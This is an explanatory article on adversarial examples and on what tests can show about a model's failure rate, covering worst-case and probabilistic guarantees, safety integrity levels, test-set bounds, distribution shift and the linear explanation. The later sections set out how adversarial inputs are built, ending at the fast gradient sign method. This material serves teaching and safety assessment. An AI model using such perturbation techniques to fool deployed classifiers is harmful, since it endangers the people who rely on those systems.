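# Adversarial examples and what can be guaranteed about a model's failure rate

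## What it means to guarantee a failure rate

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a trained model err. For example, an altered photograph may look unchanged to a person, but an image-recognition program labels it as something absurd. Such inputs matter for safety because developers normally accept a model if it makes few errors on test data not used in its training. Adversarial examples show that a model can pass such a test and still fail on inputs very close to the ones it passed. Anyone judging whether a model fails rarely enough to steer a car or read a scan therefore needs to know what claims a test result can support.

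### Classifiers, tests and the operating distribution

Much of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input and returns one of a fixed list of classes. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses the example of road signs, where the input is a camera image and the classes include "stop" and "yield". A computer stores the image as a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), which record the brightness of each pixel. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel grey image of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1.

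Nobody writes such a function by hand. Developers choose a general form with many adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and an algorithm sets the parameters so that the model makes few errors on the training data, a large collection of inputs paired with their correct classes. The developers then run the model on held-out test data, labelled inputs that played no part in training. The share it gets right is its accuracy. The share it gets wrong is an estimate of its failure rate, the share of inputs on which it gives an unacceptable output. (For a system that runs continuously, engineers may count failures per operating hour instead, so a bare "one in a million" means little until one knows the unit.)

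The estimate's reliability depends on where the test inputs came from. The operating distribution, written D below, describes how likely different inputs are when the system is in use, and the textbook assumption is that the test inputs are drawn independently from D. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot note that this assumption often fails even when nobody is attacking the system. A model that does well on carefully curated photographs may do badly on casual phone pictures, and a new camera alone can lower its accuracy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the more extreme example of a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs and so cannot correctly classify a fish.

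### The discovery of 2013

Adversarial examples break the assumption in a different way, because somebody chooses the input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found them while trying to understand which features of an image a deep network had learned to use. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by the security researchers Biggio and Roli (2017), Szegedy's team expected to see the background or the structure of the object change.

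The search started with a correctly classified image x and a wrong class l. The goal was to find the smallest change r, measured by its Euclidean length, for which f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stayed within the permitted range of brightness. A standard optimisation program searched for r using the slope of the network's error as the pixel values varied, and it found changes that people could not see. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes a picture of a school bus that the network classified correctly before the change and as an ostrich after it.

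This worked on every image the group tried. On handwritten digits, a network that misclassified 1.64% of ordinary test images got all of the altered ones wrong. Random noise did much less damage. Even when it made the digits hard for a person to read, accuracy was still 51%. So the size of a change matters less than its direction, because many tiny changes add up when they all push the output the same way. The altered images also showed transfer, which means that an adversarial example made for one model tends to fool another. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarises the finding that classifiers with different designs or different training data often misclassify the same altered image.

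Biggio and Roli object to the habit of dating the subject from Szegedy's 2013 paper. Researchers had shown in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes of wording would get a spam message past a simple filter and leave it readable, and Biggio's group found adversarial examples for neural networks in parallel with Szegedy's. The 2013 work was new because the alterations were invisible and the models were the best image classifiers of their day. NIST, the US standards institute, describes machine-learning technologies as still vulnerable to attacks.

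"Altered slightly" needs a definition before anyone can prove or measure anything about it. A perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an input that are allowed for, and two ways of measuring distance produce most of the sets in the literature. With the max norm, the set around x holds every x′ for which

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε,

so that no single pixel changes by more than ε. With the Euclidean norm it holds every x′ for which

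√((x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′ₙ − xₙ)²) ≤ ε,

which limits the total change and lets the attacker spend it anywhere. On a 784-pixel digit, moving every pixel by 0.1 gives a Euclidean distance of 28 × 0.1 = 2.8. Turning seven pixels from black to white gives only about 2.65. A Euclidean limit of 2.8 allows both alterations, while a max-norm limit of 0.1 allows the first and forbids the second. Either way the alteration has to leave the correct answer as it was. If someone paints a yield symbol over a stop sign, a classifier that answers "yield" has made no mistake.

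### Three claims

"The model rarely fails" can mean at least three things. In the table, y is the correct class of x, S is a stated set of inputs, and δ is a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution R.

| Claim | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic guarantee | Pr[f(X) ≠ Y] ≤ p, for (X, Y) drawn from D | Of the inputs that arrive in use, a share of at most p fails |
| Worst-case guarantee | f(x′) is correct for every x′ in S | No input in S fails |
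| Probabilistic robustness | Pr[f(x + δ) ≠ y] ≤ ρ, for δ drawn from R | A random perturbation of the given input x fails with probability at most ρ |

Whether a worst-case guarantee is the strongest of the three depends on S. If S contains every possible input, the guarantee means that the failure rate is zero. Usually S is the perturbation set around one test image, so a proof that the model never fails on S does not rule out failures on new images. A model can have such a guarantee around each of a thousand test images and still have a high failure rate in use.

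Probabilistic robustness, the newest of these ideas, allows a model to fail on up to a fraction ρ of the perturbations around each input. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue for it in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* on the ground that a few rare perturbations cause most of the damage, and that training a model to withstand all of them lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) distinguishes asking whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input from asking what proportion of the inputs within that distance are adversarial. He considers the first question right for security and the second right for reliability in benign settings, where a small enough risk is acceptable.

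That seems right, but the proportion depends heavily on R. Researchers often choose uniform noise because it is convenient, but fog or a scratched lens may not resemble it. Definitions of robustness also differ. Zhao counts a perturbation as harmless if it leaves the output unchanged, whereas Robey and colleagues require the output to be correct, so a model that is consistently wrong about an image is robust only by Zhao's definition.

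### One failing input in a million

Suppose a controller operates the door to a room containing a robot arm. It reads twenty on-off sensors, which have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns, and outputs "open" or "stay shut". It gives the right output for all patterns but one, for which it opens the door while the arm is moving. If every pattern is equally likely, the failure rate is just under one in a million inputs. A probabilistic guarantee with p = 0.000001 is therefore true, but a worst-case guarantee over all patterns is false.

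If people use the door ten times a day and patterns arrive by chance, the failure happens about once in 287 years, which is harmless for most purposes. With ten thousand such doors it would happen about 35 times a year, and the risk would have to be judged again. A saboteur who knows the bad pattern and can set the sensors will open the door onto a moving arm at every attempt. A worker who stumbles on the pattern and notices that it saves waiting will use it every morning, without meaning any harm. The controller and the number of failing inputs are the same in each case, but the inputs are chosen differently. The failure rate of one in a million holds only when patterns arrive by chance.

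An attacker who can flip only one sensor can rarely make the small controller fail, because only twenty patterns are one sensor away from the bad one. In image classifiers, by contrast, Szegedy and colleagues found a failing input close to every image they tried. A model can have a failure close to every input and still fail rarely. For example, suppose a larger controller has 1,048,575 sensors, numbered from 1 upwards, with each number written as twenty binary digits. For any pattern, we add the numbers of the sensors that are on, column by column and without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The controller fails exactly when the total is twenty zeros.

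There are 1,048,576 possible totals, all equally likely if the patterns are, so the failure rate is the same as before. But consider any pattern that the controller gets right. Its total is not zero, which means that the total is itself the number of some sensor. Flip that sensor and the total becomes zero. Every correctly handled input is one flip away from a failure, even though a flip chosen at random causes one with a probability of less than one in a million. The probabilistic guarantee holds, probabilistic robustness holds around every correctly handled input, and a worst-case guarantee against a single flip holds nowhere. (The construction is the Hamming code, which engineers normally use to correct errors.)

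Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs to their networks are so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies near virtually every test image. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), a set of reading-group slides, records a participant's remark that errors on a dense set of inputs need not affect the average error at all, and the presenter's reply that it would be hard to prove such a set exists. The slides also suggest that nothing had gone wrong in training. Ten million images are very few points in a space with so many dimensions, and training a network to give good answers at those points does little to constrain its answers between them.

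### What a test can support

This suggests that tests support only probabilistic guarantees, and that adversarial examples are the counterexamples that stop us from extending those to a worst-case guarantee. That thesis still has to be checked against the evidence on attacks and proofs. It has one exception, which is that if there are few enough inputs to test them all, testing can prove a worst-case guarantee. An engineer could test every input to the twenty-sensor controller in an afternoon, but the 784-pixel digits, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, have about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images, far too many to test.

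Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot go further than the thesis, arguing that testing gives a lower bound on the failure rate, while security needs an upper bound. An engineer who has found n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, but wants to know that at most n do. Their argument holds for the number of failing inputs, but not for the failure rate over a distribution, which random testing does bound from above. The two are easy to confuse because both are called the failure rate.

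A model that rarely fails against one attack may still be vulnerable to another, and researchers have overlooked this before. Biggio and Roli recount how Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded for 0.025% of the malicious files they tested against one nonlinear version, and they supposed that its nonlinearity made it robust. Biggio's group then built an attack for nonlinear models that follows the slope of the classifier's output, and Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that such PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

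### Two uncertainties

Even a sound probabilistic guarantee involves two probabilities that people tend to confuse. The first is the failure rate, which *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) defines as θ = Pr[f(X) ≠ Y]. It is a fixed number that depends on the model and on D, and nobody observes it directly. The second concerns the estimate of θ. If the model fails on K of m independent test inputs, the estimate is K/m, which varies from one test set to another with a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/m). A model with a true failure rate of 1% will fail on about 100 of 10,000 test inputs, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the estimate will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. Testing on more inputs narrows that range but doesn't change the true failure rate.

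*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends reporting results with a test set bound, which is an upper limit on the true failure rate θ computed from K, m and a chosen small number δ. Over repeated draws of the test set, the limit is at or above θ with probability at least 1 − δ. In the statement "at most one failure per thousand inputs, with 95% confidence", the first figure is the limit on the failure rate for future inputs. The 95% means that a developer who repeatedly computed the limit from fresh test sets would get one below the true rate at most 5% of the time. Neither figure accounts for a test set drawn from the wrong distribution.

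Chance can enter a worst-case guarantee in the same way. Randomised smoothing averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input to certify a distance within which no alteration changes the averaged answer. Zhao classes it with the worst-case methods despite the noise, because the claim covers every alteration within that distance. If the certificate comes "with 99.9% confidence", the remaining 0.1% is the chance that sampling error made the certified distance too large, not the share of alterations that succeed.

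## Setting an acceptable failure rate and testing for it

An upper limit on a failure rate is useful only to someone who already knows how low the rate has to be. Engineers who build aircraft or railway signals set that figure before they test, based on the harm a failure could cause.

### Tolerable risk and safety integrity levels

In safety engineering, risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level society accepts in a given setting, and a system is safe if its risk is below that level. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives examples of how the level varies. The same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in airline service than in military use, and the Wright brothers accepted more risk than people do today. Commercial jets in 2022 had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, so a person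 who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

Engineers then divide the tolerable risk among the parts of the system. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment, grades each safety function by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The unit depends on how the function operates. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* distinguishes the probability of failure on demand, for functions that act only when triggered, from the probability of failure per hour, for functions that run continuously. An emergency shutdown is measured per demand and a flight control system per hour.

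| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous operation) | Dangerous failures per demand (occasional use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for the traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for fly-by-wire flight controls. Critical systems in civil aircraft must usually have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Such a strict limit makes sense because the risk adds up across a fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a system at this level has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

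IEC 61508 also recommends development practices, which get stricter with each level, but following them is not evidence of a particular failure rate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the debate after twenty years and were astonished that users of the standard still did not agree on what building a system to a given SIL proves about its reliability.

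### Errors per image and failures per hour

Image classifiers look hopeless by these standards. On ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare classifiers, an error rate of 5% counts as excellent. The National Academies set this beside critical subsystems with failure rates below 10⁻⁹, and conclude that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap. (They print the second figure as a success rate of 99.99999999%, which is one failure in ten billion, but a factor of ten hardly matters here.)

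The 5% is a share of images, while the 10⁻⁹ is a rate of subsystem failures, normally per hour. To compare them, you need to know how many images the system processes and what happens when it gets one wrong. A camera system that classifies ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, and at a failure rate of 5% per image it gets 1,800 wrong. If every wrong image caused a dangerous failure, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image (10⁻⁹/36,000). The gap would then be far wider than a direct comparison of the committee's figures implies.

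But one misclassified image rarely causes an accident. Suppose that a car hits a pedestrian only if the classifier misses her in ten consecutive images. If the errors were independent, ten misses in a row would have a probability of 0.05¹⁰ and would happen about 3.5 times in a billion hours, which is within SIL 4. Consecutive images are nearly identical, however, so a classifier that misses a pedestrian in one will probably miss her in the next. A 5% failure rate per image is therefore compatible with almost any failure rate per hour, and an engineer who wants to know the hourly rate has to measure how long the runs of errors are.

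For a function that acts on demand, the conversion is simpler. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a classifier's expected error under the operating distribution is the standard's probability of failure on demand. If every misclassification counts as a dangerous failure, an expected error of 5% falls in the SIL 1 band. A model with that error could therefore meet the numerical target in a shutdown system that uses it once a year, but miss every target in a car that uses it ten times a second.

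### What a clean test supports

Suppose a model handles n independent test inputs without a failure. If its true failure rate per input is θ, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The higher θ is, the less likely a clean result becomes, and the 95% upper limit is the value of θ at which its probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is about −θ, so the upper limit is about 3/n. If a model makes no errors on 10,000 images, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.03% per image.

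The same rule applies to hours of operation if failures arrive at a constant rate. To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, engineers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Even the least demanding end of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ per hour, requires 300,000 failure-free hours. One machine would need 34 years to accumulate them, but a hundred identical machines could do it in about four months.

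If a failure occurs during the test, the test has to run longer. With k failures in n trials, the upper limit is the value of θ at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5%. When failures are rare, the limit is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. A test that allows for one failure therefore has to run for 4.7 billion hours to support the same claim.

The test also rejects many good systems. A system whose failure rate is exactly on target passes the 3/n test only 5% of the time. A system with a tenth of the target failure rate passes about 74% of the time, and to pass 95% of the time, a system needs a failure rate nearly sixty times lower than the target.

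Most trained models make some errors on a test, and an interval is then more informative than an upper limit. If a network misclassifies 94 of 10,000 test images, the exact 95% binomial interval for its failure rate runs from 0.76% to 1.15%. The lower end is the failure rate at which 94 or more errors would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which 94 or fewer would have that probability. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations gives nearly the same interval, 0.75% to 1.13%. When a test finds no errors, however, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. Neither interval limits how often the network fails when an attacker chooses the images.

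### The limits of reliability testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still be too little data to estimate the failure rate well.

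They also asked whether finding and repairing faults could shorten the wait. Reliability growth models use past failures and repairs to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, it would take 23 repairs to reach the mission's requirement, which is 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system processing ten inputs a second. But by then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

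Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and each later repair removes a fault that causes failures less often. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the system.

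Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system in use receives one input a day, the expected wait drops to 1.3 years. For a model that reads medical scans, the limit would be the supply of labelled scans rather than computing time. A computer can run the model on stored scans day and night, but 1.3 years of testing would need about 400 million different scans, each with a reliable diagnosis to compare with the model's answer. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about simulation. Cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt is now whether the simulator and the program that judges the answers can be trusted.

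*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* shows how IEC 61508 handles the problem. One part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, and another recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. (Sampling methods that steer towards rare failures need fewer trials, at the price of further assumptions.)

### Adding what is known before the test

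Littlewood and Strigini reached the limit by a Bayesian route. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it on the test results. For an assessor who starts from complete ignorance, t₀ hours without a failure give

Pr(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires having already observed a billion. A stronger prior helps, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that prior. In one of their examples, an assessor who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must already believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

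One reply is that assessors often do know something beforehand, from the design, from similar products or from proofs about parts of the system. The difficulty is that hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states, for instance, only that the failure rate is at most ε with probability φ, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits this statement. If the target p is larger than ε, that prior puts probability φ exactly at ε and all the rest just above p. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is at most p is then at least

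φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is no more than a tenth of the target, p. She then needs about 0.83/p failure-free trials, instead of 3/p, to be 95% sure that the system meets the target. That reduction is worthwhile if the target is one failure in ten thousand demands, but a target of one failure in a billion hours would still require about 95,000 years of testing. If she is only 50% sure at the start, she needs 3.3/p trials, so her prior evidence doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

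For simple programs with exact specifications, assessors sometimes claim a probability that the program has no faults, which would make ε zero. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone can make this claim for a trained model, because its failures are too easy to find. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes instead to derive prior evidence from checks of the model's robustness around individual inputs, combined with an estimate of how likely different inputs are in use. Earlier work on self-driving cars by some of the same researchers had a Bayesian mechanism for including knowledge of the car's components, but did not discuss where to get that knowledge.

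Another idea is to combine several models. If two models each failed on one input in 10,000, and did so independently, both would fail on only one in 100 million, and each could be tested separately with far fewer inputs than the pair would need. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program. The combination was more reliable than a single version, but much less reliable than it would have been if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Trained models have this problem too, since adversarial examples made for one model often fool others.

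The limit to what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. Others have credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but they did not conclude that one exists. When a requirement is too strict for testing to confirm, they see three honest options: deploying the system with limited confidence, not deploying it, or openly setting a less strict requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk. That seems more useful than keeping a strict requirement on paper and accepting evidence that cannot support it.

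### How many miles are enough

Driverless cars are the best-known case. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treated each mile as a trial and asked how far the cars must drive to show that they match human drivers. They used the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

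| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That the car beats the human rate, if it is in fact 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

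The first row comes from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles in the last row. Kalra and Paddock regard even these figures as optimistic, because the calculations treat the human rate as known and constant. Injuries and crashes are under-reported, and the human death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

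"Driving to Safety" reported in 2016 that Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, announced in July 2025 that its cars had passed 100 million miles with no human driver. At 2013 rates, human drivers would cause about 77 reported injuries and one death over that distance. That is enough driving to detect a large difference in injuries, and Waymo has published comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the cities where it operates. It is not enough to compare deaths, because even if nobody had died, 100 million miles would support only an upper limit of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

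National figures for human drivers cover motorways, country roads and motorcycles, so a self-driving fleet that works only in certain cities needs a human benchmark from the same streets. The software also changes as the fleet accumulates miles, and miles that an earlier version drove count towards the current version's record only if there is a separate reason to believe that the updates made nothing worse.

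### Bounds from learning theory

Statistical learning theory offers an upper limit on the failure rate without any held-out test. Suppose that training could have produced any of N different functions, and that the one it did produce fails on a share θ̂ of the m training inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

θ ≤ θ̂ + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)].

For a function fixed in advance, the probability that a test on m random inputs understates its failure rate by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). But training selects the function after seeing the data, and it may select one whose failure rate on those data is low only by chance. The bound therefore has to hold at once for all N functions that training could select. Adding up their probabilities gives a bound of N·e^(−2mt²), and solving this for m or t produces a ln N term.

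For neural networks that term is very large. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each could be any of 2^(32,000,000) functions, so ln N is about 22 million. With 60,000 training images, the formula adds 13.6 to the training error. The resulting upper bound on the failure rate is at least 1,360%, which guarantees nothing because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. If the developers instead fix the function before testing it on a separate set of 10,000 images, N is 1, and the added term at 95% confidence is only 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

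Theorists have found tighter bounds, for example by replacing ln N with the length of a short description of the trained network, and some of these limit the failure rate to below 100%. But even with no training errors, a bound of this type cannot get below about 3/m. A clean held-out test of the same size achieves that with much less work, so engineers seldom use these bounds. The National Academies mention such guarantees only briefly, commenting that practice violates their assumptions.

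### How the assumptions break

Held-out tests depend on much the same assumptions. The test inputs must be independent draws from the operating distribution, that distribution must not change, and no one can have used the test set to choose or improve the model.

Independence usually fails because inputs come in groups. Ten thousand images may be a hundred images from each of a hundred video clips. If the model tends to get a whole clip right or wrong, the test contains only about a hundred independent trials, and a result with no errors supports an upper limit of 3% rather than 0.03%. The same happens with many scans of one patient, or many hours on one stretch of road. Errors bunched in a few clips or patients are a sign of this problem, but a test with no errors can't show it, so the testers have to count the independent groups before they begin.

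Reusing a test set makes a model look better than it is. Suppose developers train a hundred models, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and test them all on the same 10,000 images. By luck alone, the best of them will probably show a failure rate of about 0.75%. The usual calculation then gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.9%, which is below the true rate. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the hundred models raises the limit to about 1.1%, but this correction works only if the developers count every model they tried. Repairing a model's errors and running the same test again is worse, because a second test without failures shows only that the model now handles those inputs. Developers can detect the effect of reuse by testing the model on a fresh test set from the same source, where its failure rate will be higher.

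A difference between the distribution behind the test inputs and the one the system meets in use is called distribution shift. Even a very small one can matter. If a share s of the inputs in use is of a kind that the test did not contain, and the model fails on a share q of those, the overall failure rate becomes

(1 − s)θ + sq.

Suppose the test supported a failure rate θ of at most 0.03%. If one input in a thousand is of a new kind and the model fails on half of them, they add 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate, which is more than the original limit. If the target is one failure in a billion, an unfamiliar kind of input can push the rate above it even if it appears only once in a hundred million inputs.

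The failure rate can also change if the test included every kind of input but in different proportions from those in use. Suppose a model misses 2% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of healthy scans. In a screening programme where 10% of patients have a tumour, it fails on 0.65% of scans. In a specialist clinic where half of patients have one, the same model fails on 1.25%. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the reliability of ordinary software also differs from site to site. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

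Shift can be hard to detect. Operators can observe a rise in the failure rate directly only if someone keeps checking a sample of the model's answers during use. Without such checks, they can still compare the inputs and outputs with those from the test, and might notice that images have become darker or that the model reports twice as many tumours as before. This can reveal a change in most of the inputs, but it will probably miss a rare new kind. According to the National Academies, existing methods also have difficulty deciding whether the training data cover an individual new input, partly because every image is far from every other when compared by raw pixels.

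## Making an input that fails: the linear explanation

Distribution shift usually happens by accident, but an attacker can cause it on purpose. She can also send the same failing input repeatedly, like the saboteur at the robot-arm door. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) treats this repetition as a separate violation of the assumption that inputs arrive independently.

How much this matters depends on how hard failing inputs are to find. Szegedy and colleagues ran a numerical search for each image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy posted in 2014 and published in 2015, replaced that search with a single step that takes little computation. The paper argues that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, whereas researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity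 of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting.

### Small changes to a weighted sum

The simplest classifiers compute a weighted sum of their inputs,

s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and choose between two classes according to whether the score s is positive. Training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b. Logistic regression, a standard model of this kind, also turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 means 50%.

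Suppose an attacker may change each input xᵢ by an amount ηᵢ of at most ε in either direction. The score then shifts by

w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ.

Each term is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as its weight, which makes the term ε|wᵢ|. If the average size of a weight is m, the n terms add up to

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

No other change within the limit shifts the score further. The limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, so the shift grows with the number of pixels. In a large image, changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

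Digital images often record brightness in only 256 steps, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that a classifier should not change its output when every pixel has moved by less than that. But a weighted sum responds to any pattern that lines up with its weights, however faint, and barely responds to much stronger patterns that do not. They call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary picture.

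The shift is proportional to n only if the weights stay the same size. Developers usually start training with smaller weights when a model has more inputs, often in proportion to 1/√n, and the shift εmn then grows like √n. This growth is slower, but the shift can still be large because a photograph has hundreds of thousands of inputs.

### One chosen step and a billion random ones

Suppose a logistic regression model tells 7s from 3s in images of 784 pixels, and a positive score means "7". For simplicity, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. A picture of a 3 gets a score of −2, so the model gives it a 12% probability of being a 7 and classifies it correctly. An attacker may change each pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. She raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative one. This raises the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92, to 1.92, and the model now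 gives the picture an 87% probability of being a 7.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down. The changes are just as large, but their effects on the score mostly cancel. Each change moves the score up or down by 0.005, and the sum of 784 such moves has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The probability of a 7 usually stays between about 10.5% and 13.5%.

To flip the decision, the random changes would have to shift the score by at least 2. That takes at least 592 tosses in the attacker's favour, when the expected number is 392. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms is likely to stray from its average, gives

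Pr[shift ≥ 2] ≤ exp(−2 × 2² / (784 × 0.01²)) ≈ exp(−102) < 10⁻⁴⁴,

where 0.01 is the distance between the two values that each term can take. The same limit holds for any noise that moves each pixel independently by at most 0.1 and averages zero.

A tester who tries a billion random changes to this image will almost certainly see no failures, and the 3/n rule will then give an upper limit of three failures per billion altered images. That limit is correct, and far above the true rate, which is below 10⁻⁴⁴ under this noise. Yet the change the attacker chose causes a failure every time, so even overwhelming evidence that random changes almost never cause a failure does not show that no change causes one. The controller described earlier, which failed one flip away from every correct input, was an artificial construction, but the classifier here is a weighted sum, which is one of the most ordinary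 kinds.

In this example, a signed change of just over 0.051 per pixel flips the decision. For a typical random change to shift the score by 2, it would have to be about 1.43 per pixel, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The ratio between the two is √784, or 28. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through a similar case with 2,500 inputs, in which a linear classifier is robust to random noise at least 15 times larger than the adversarial change that flips its decision.

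*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that the factor of about √n holds for linear classifiers in general, and for nonlinear ones if the boundaries between their classes curve only slightly. It also shows that if an attacker controls only a random 1% of the directions in which an image can vary, the smallest change that works is only about ten times larger than with full control. Noise that is mostly random and only slightly adversarial can therefore still make a classifier fail.

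The worked example ignores that a black pixel cannot get any darker. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a collection of attack software with an option to clip altered pixels to the permitted range. If every pixel were pure black or pure white and clipping cancelled half of the attacker's changes, the score would end at −0.04, just short of a flip. To flip it, she would need to change each pixel by slightly more than 0.102.

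### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but over a short distance it may behave much like one. Training works by reducing a cost J(θ, x, y), which is high when a network with parameters θ gives a low probability to the correct class y of an input x. For a small change η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + … + gₙηₙ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the cost with respect to pixel i, or how fast the cost rises as that pixel gets brighter. The part that depends on η is a weighted sum with slopes in place of weights, so the earlier argument applies again. The most damaging change within the limit is ηᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) for every pixel, which the usual notation writes as

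η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

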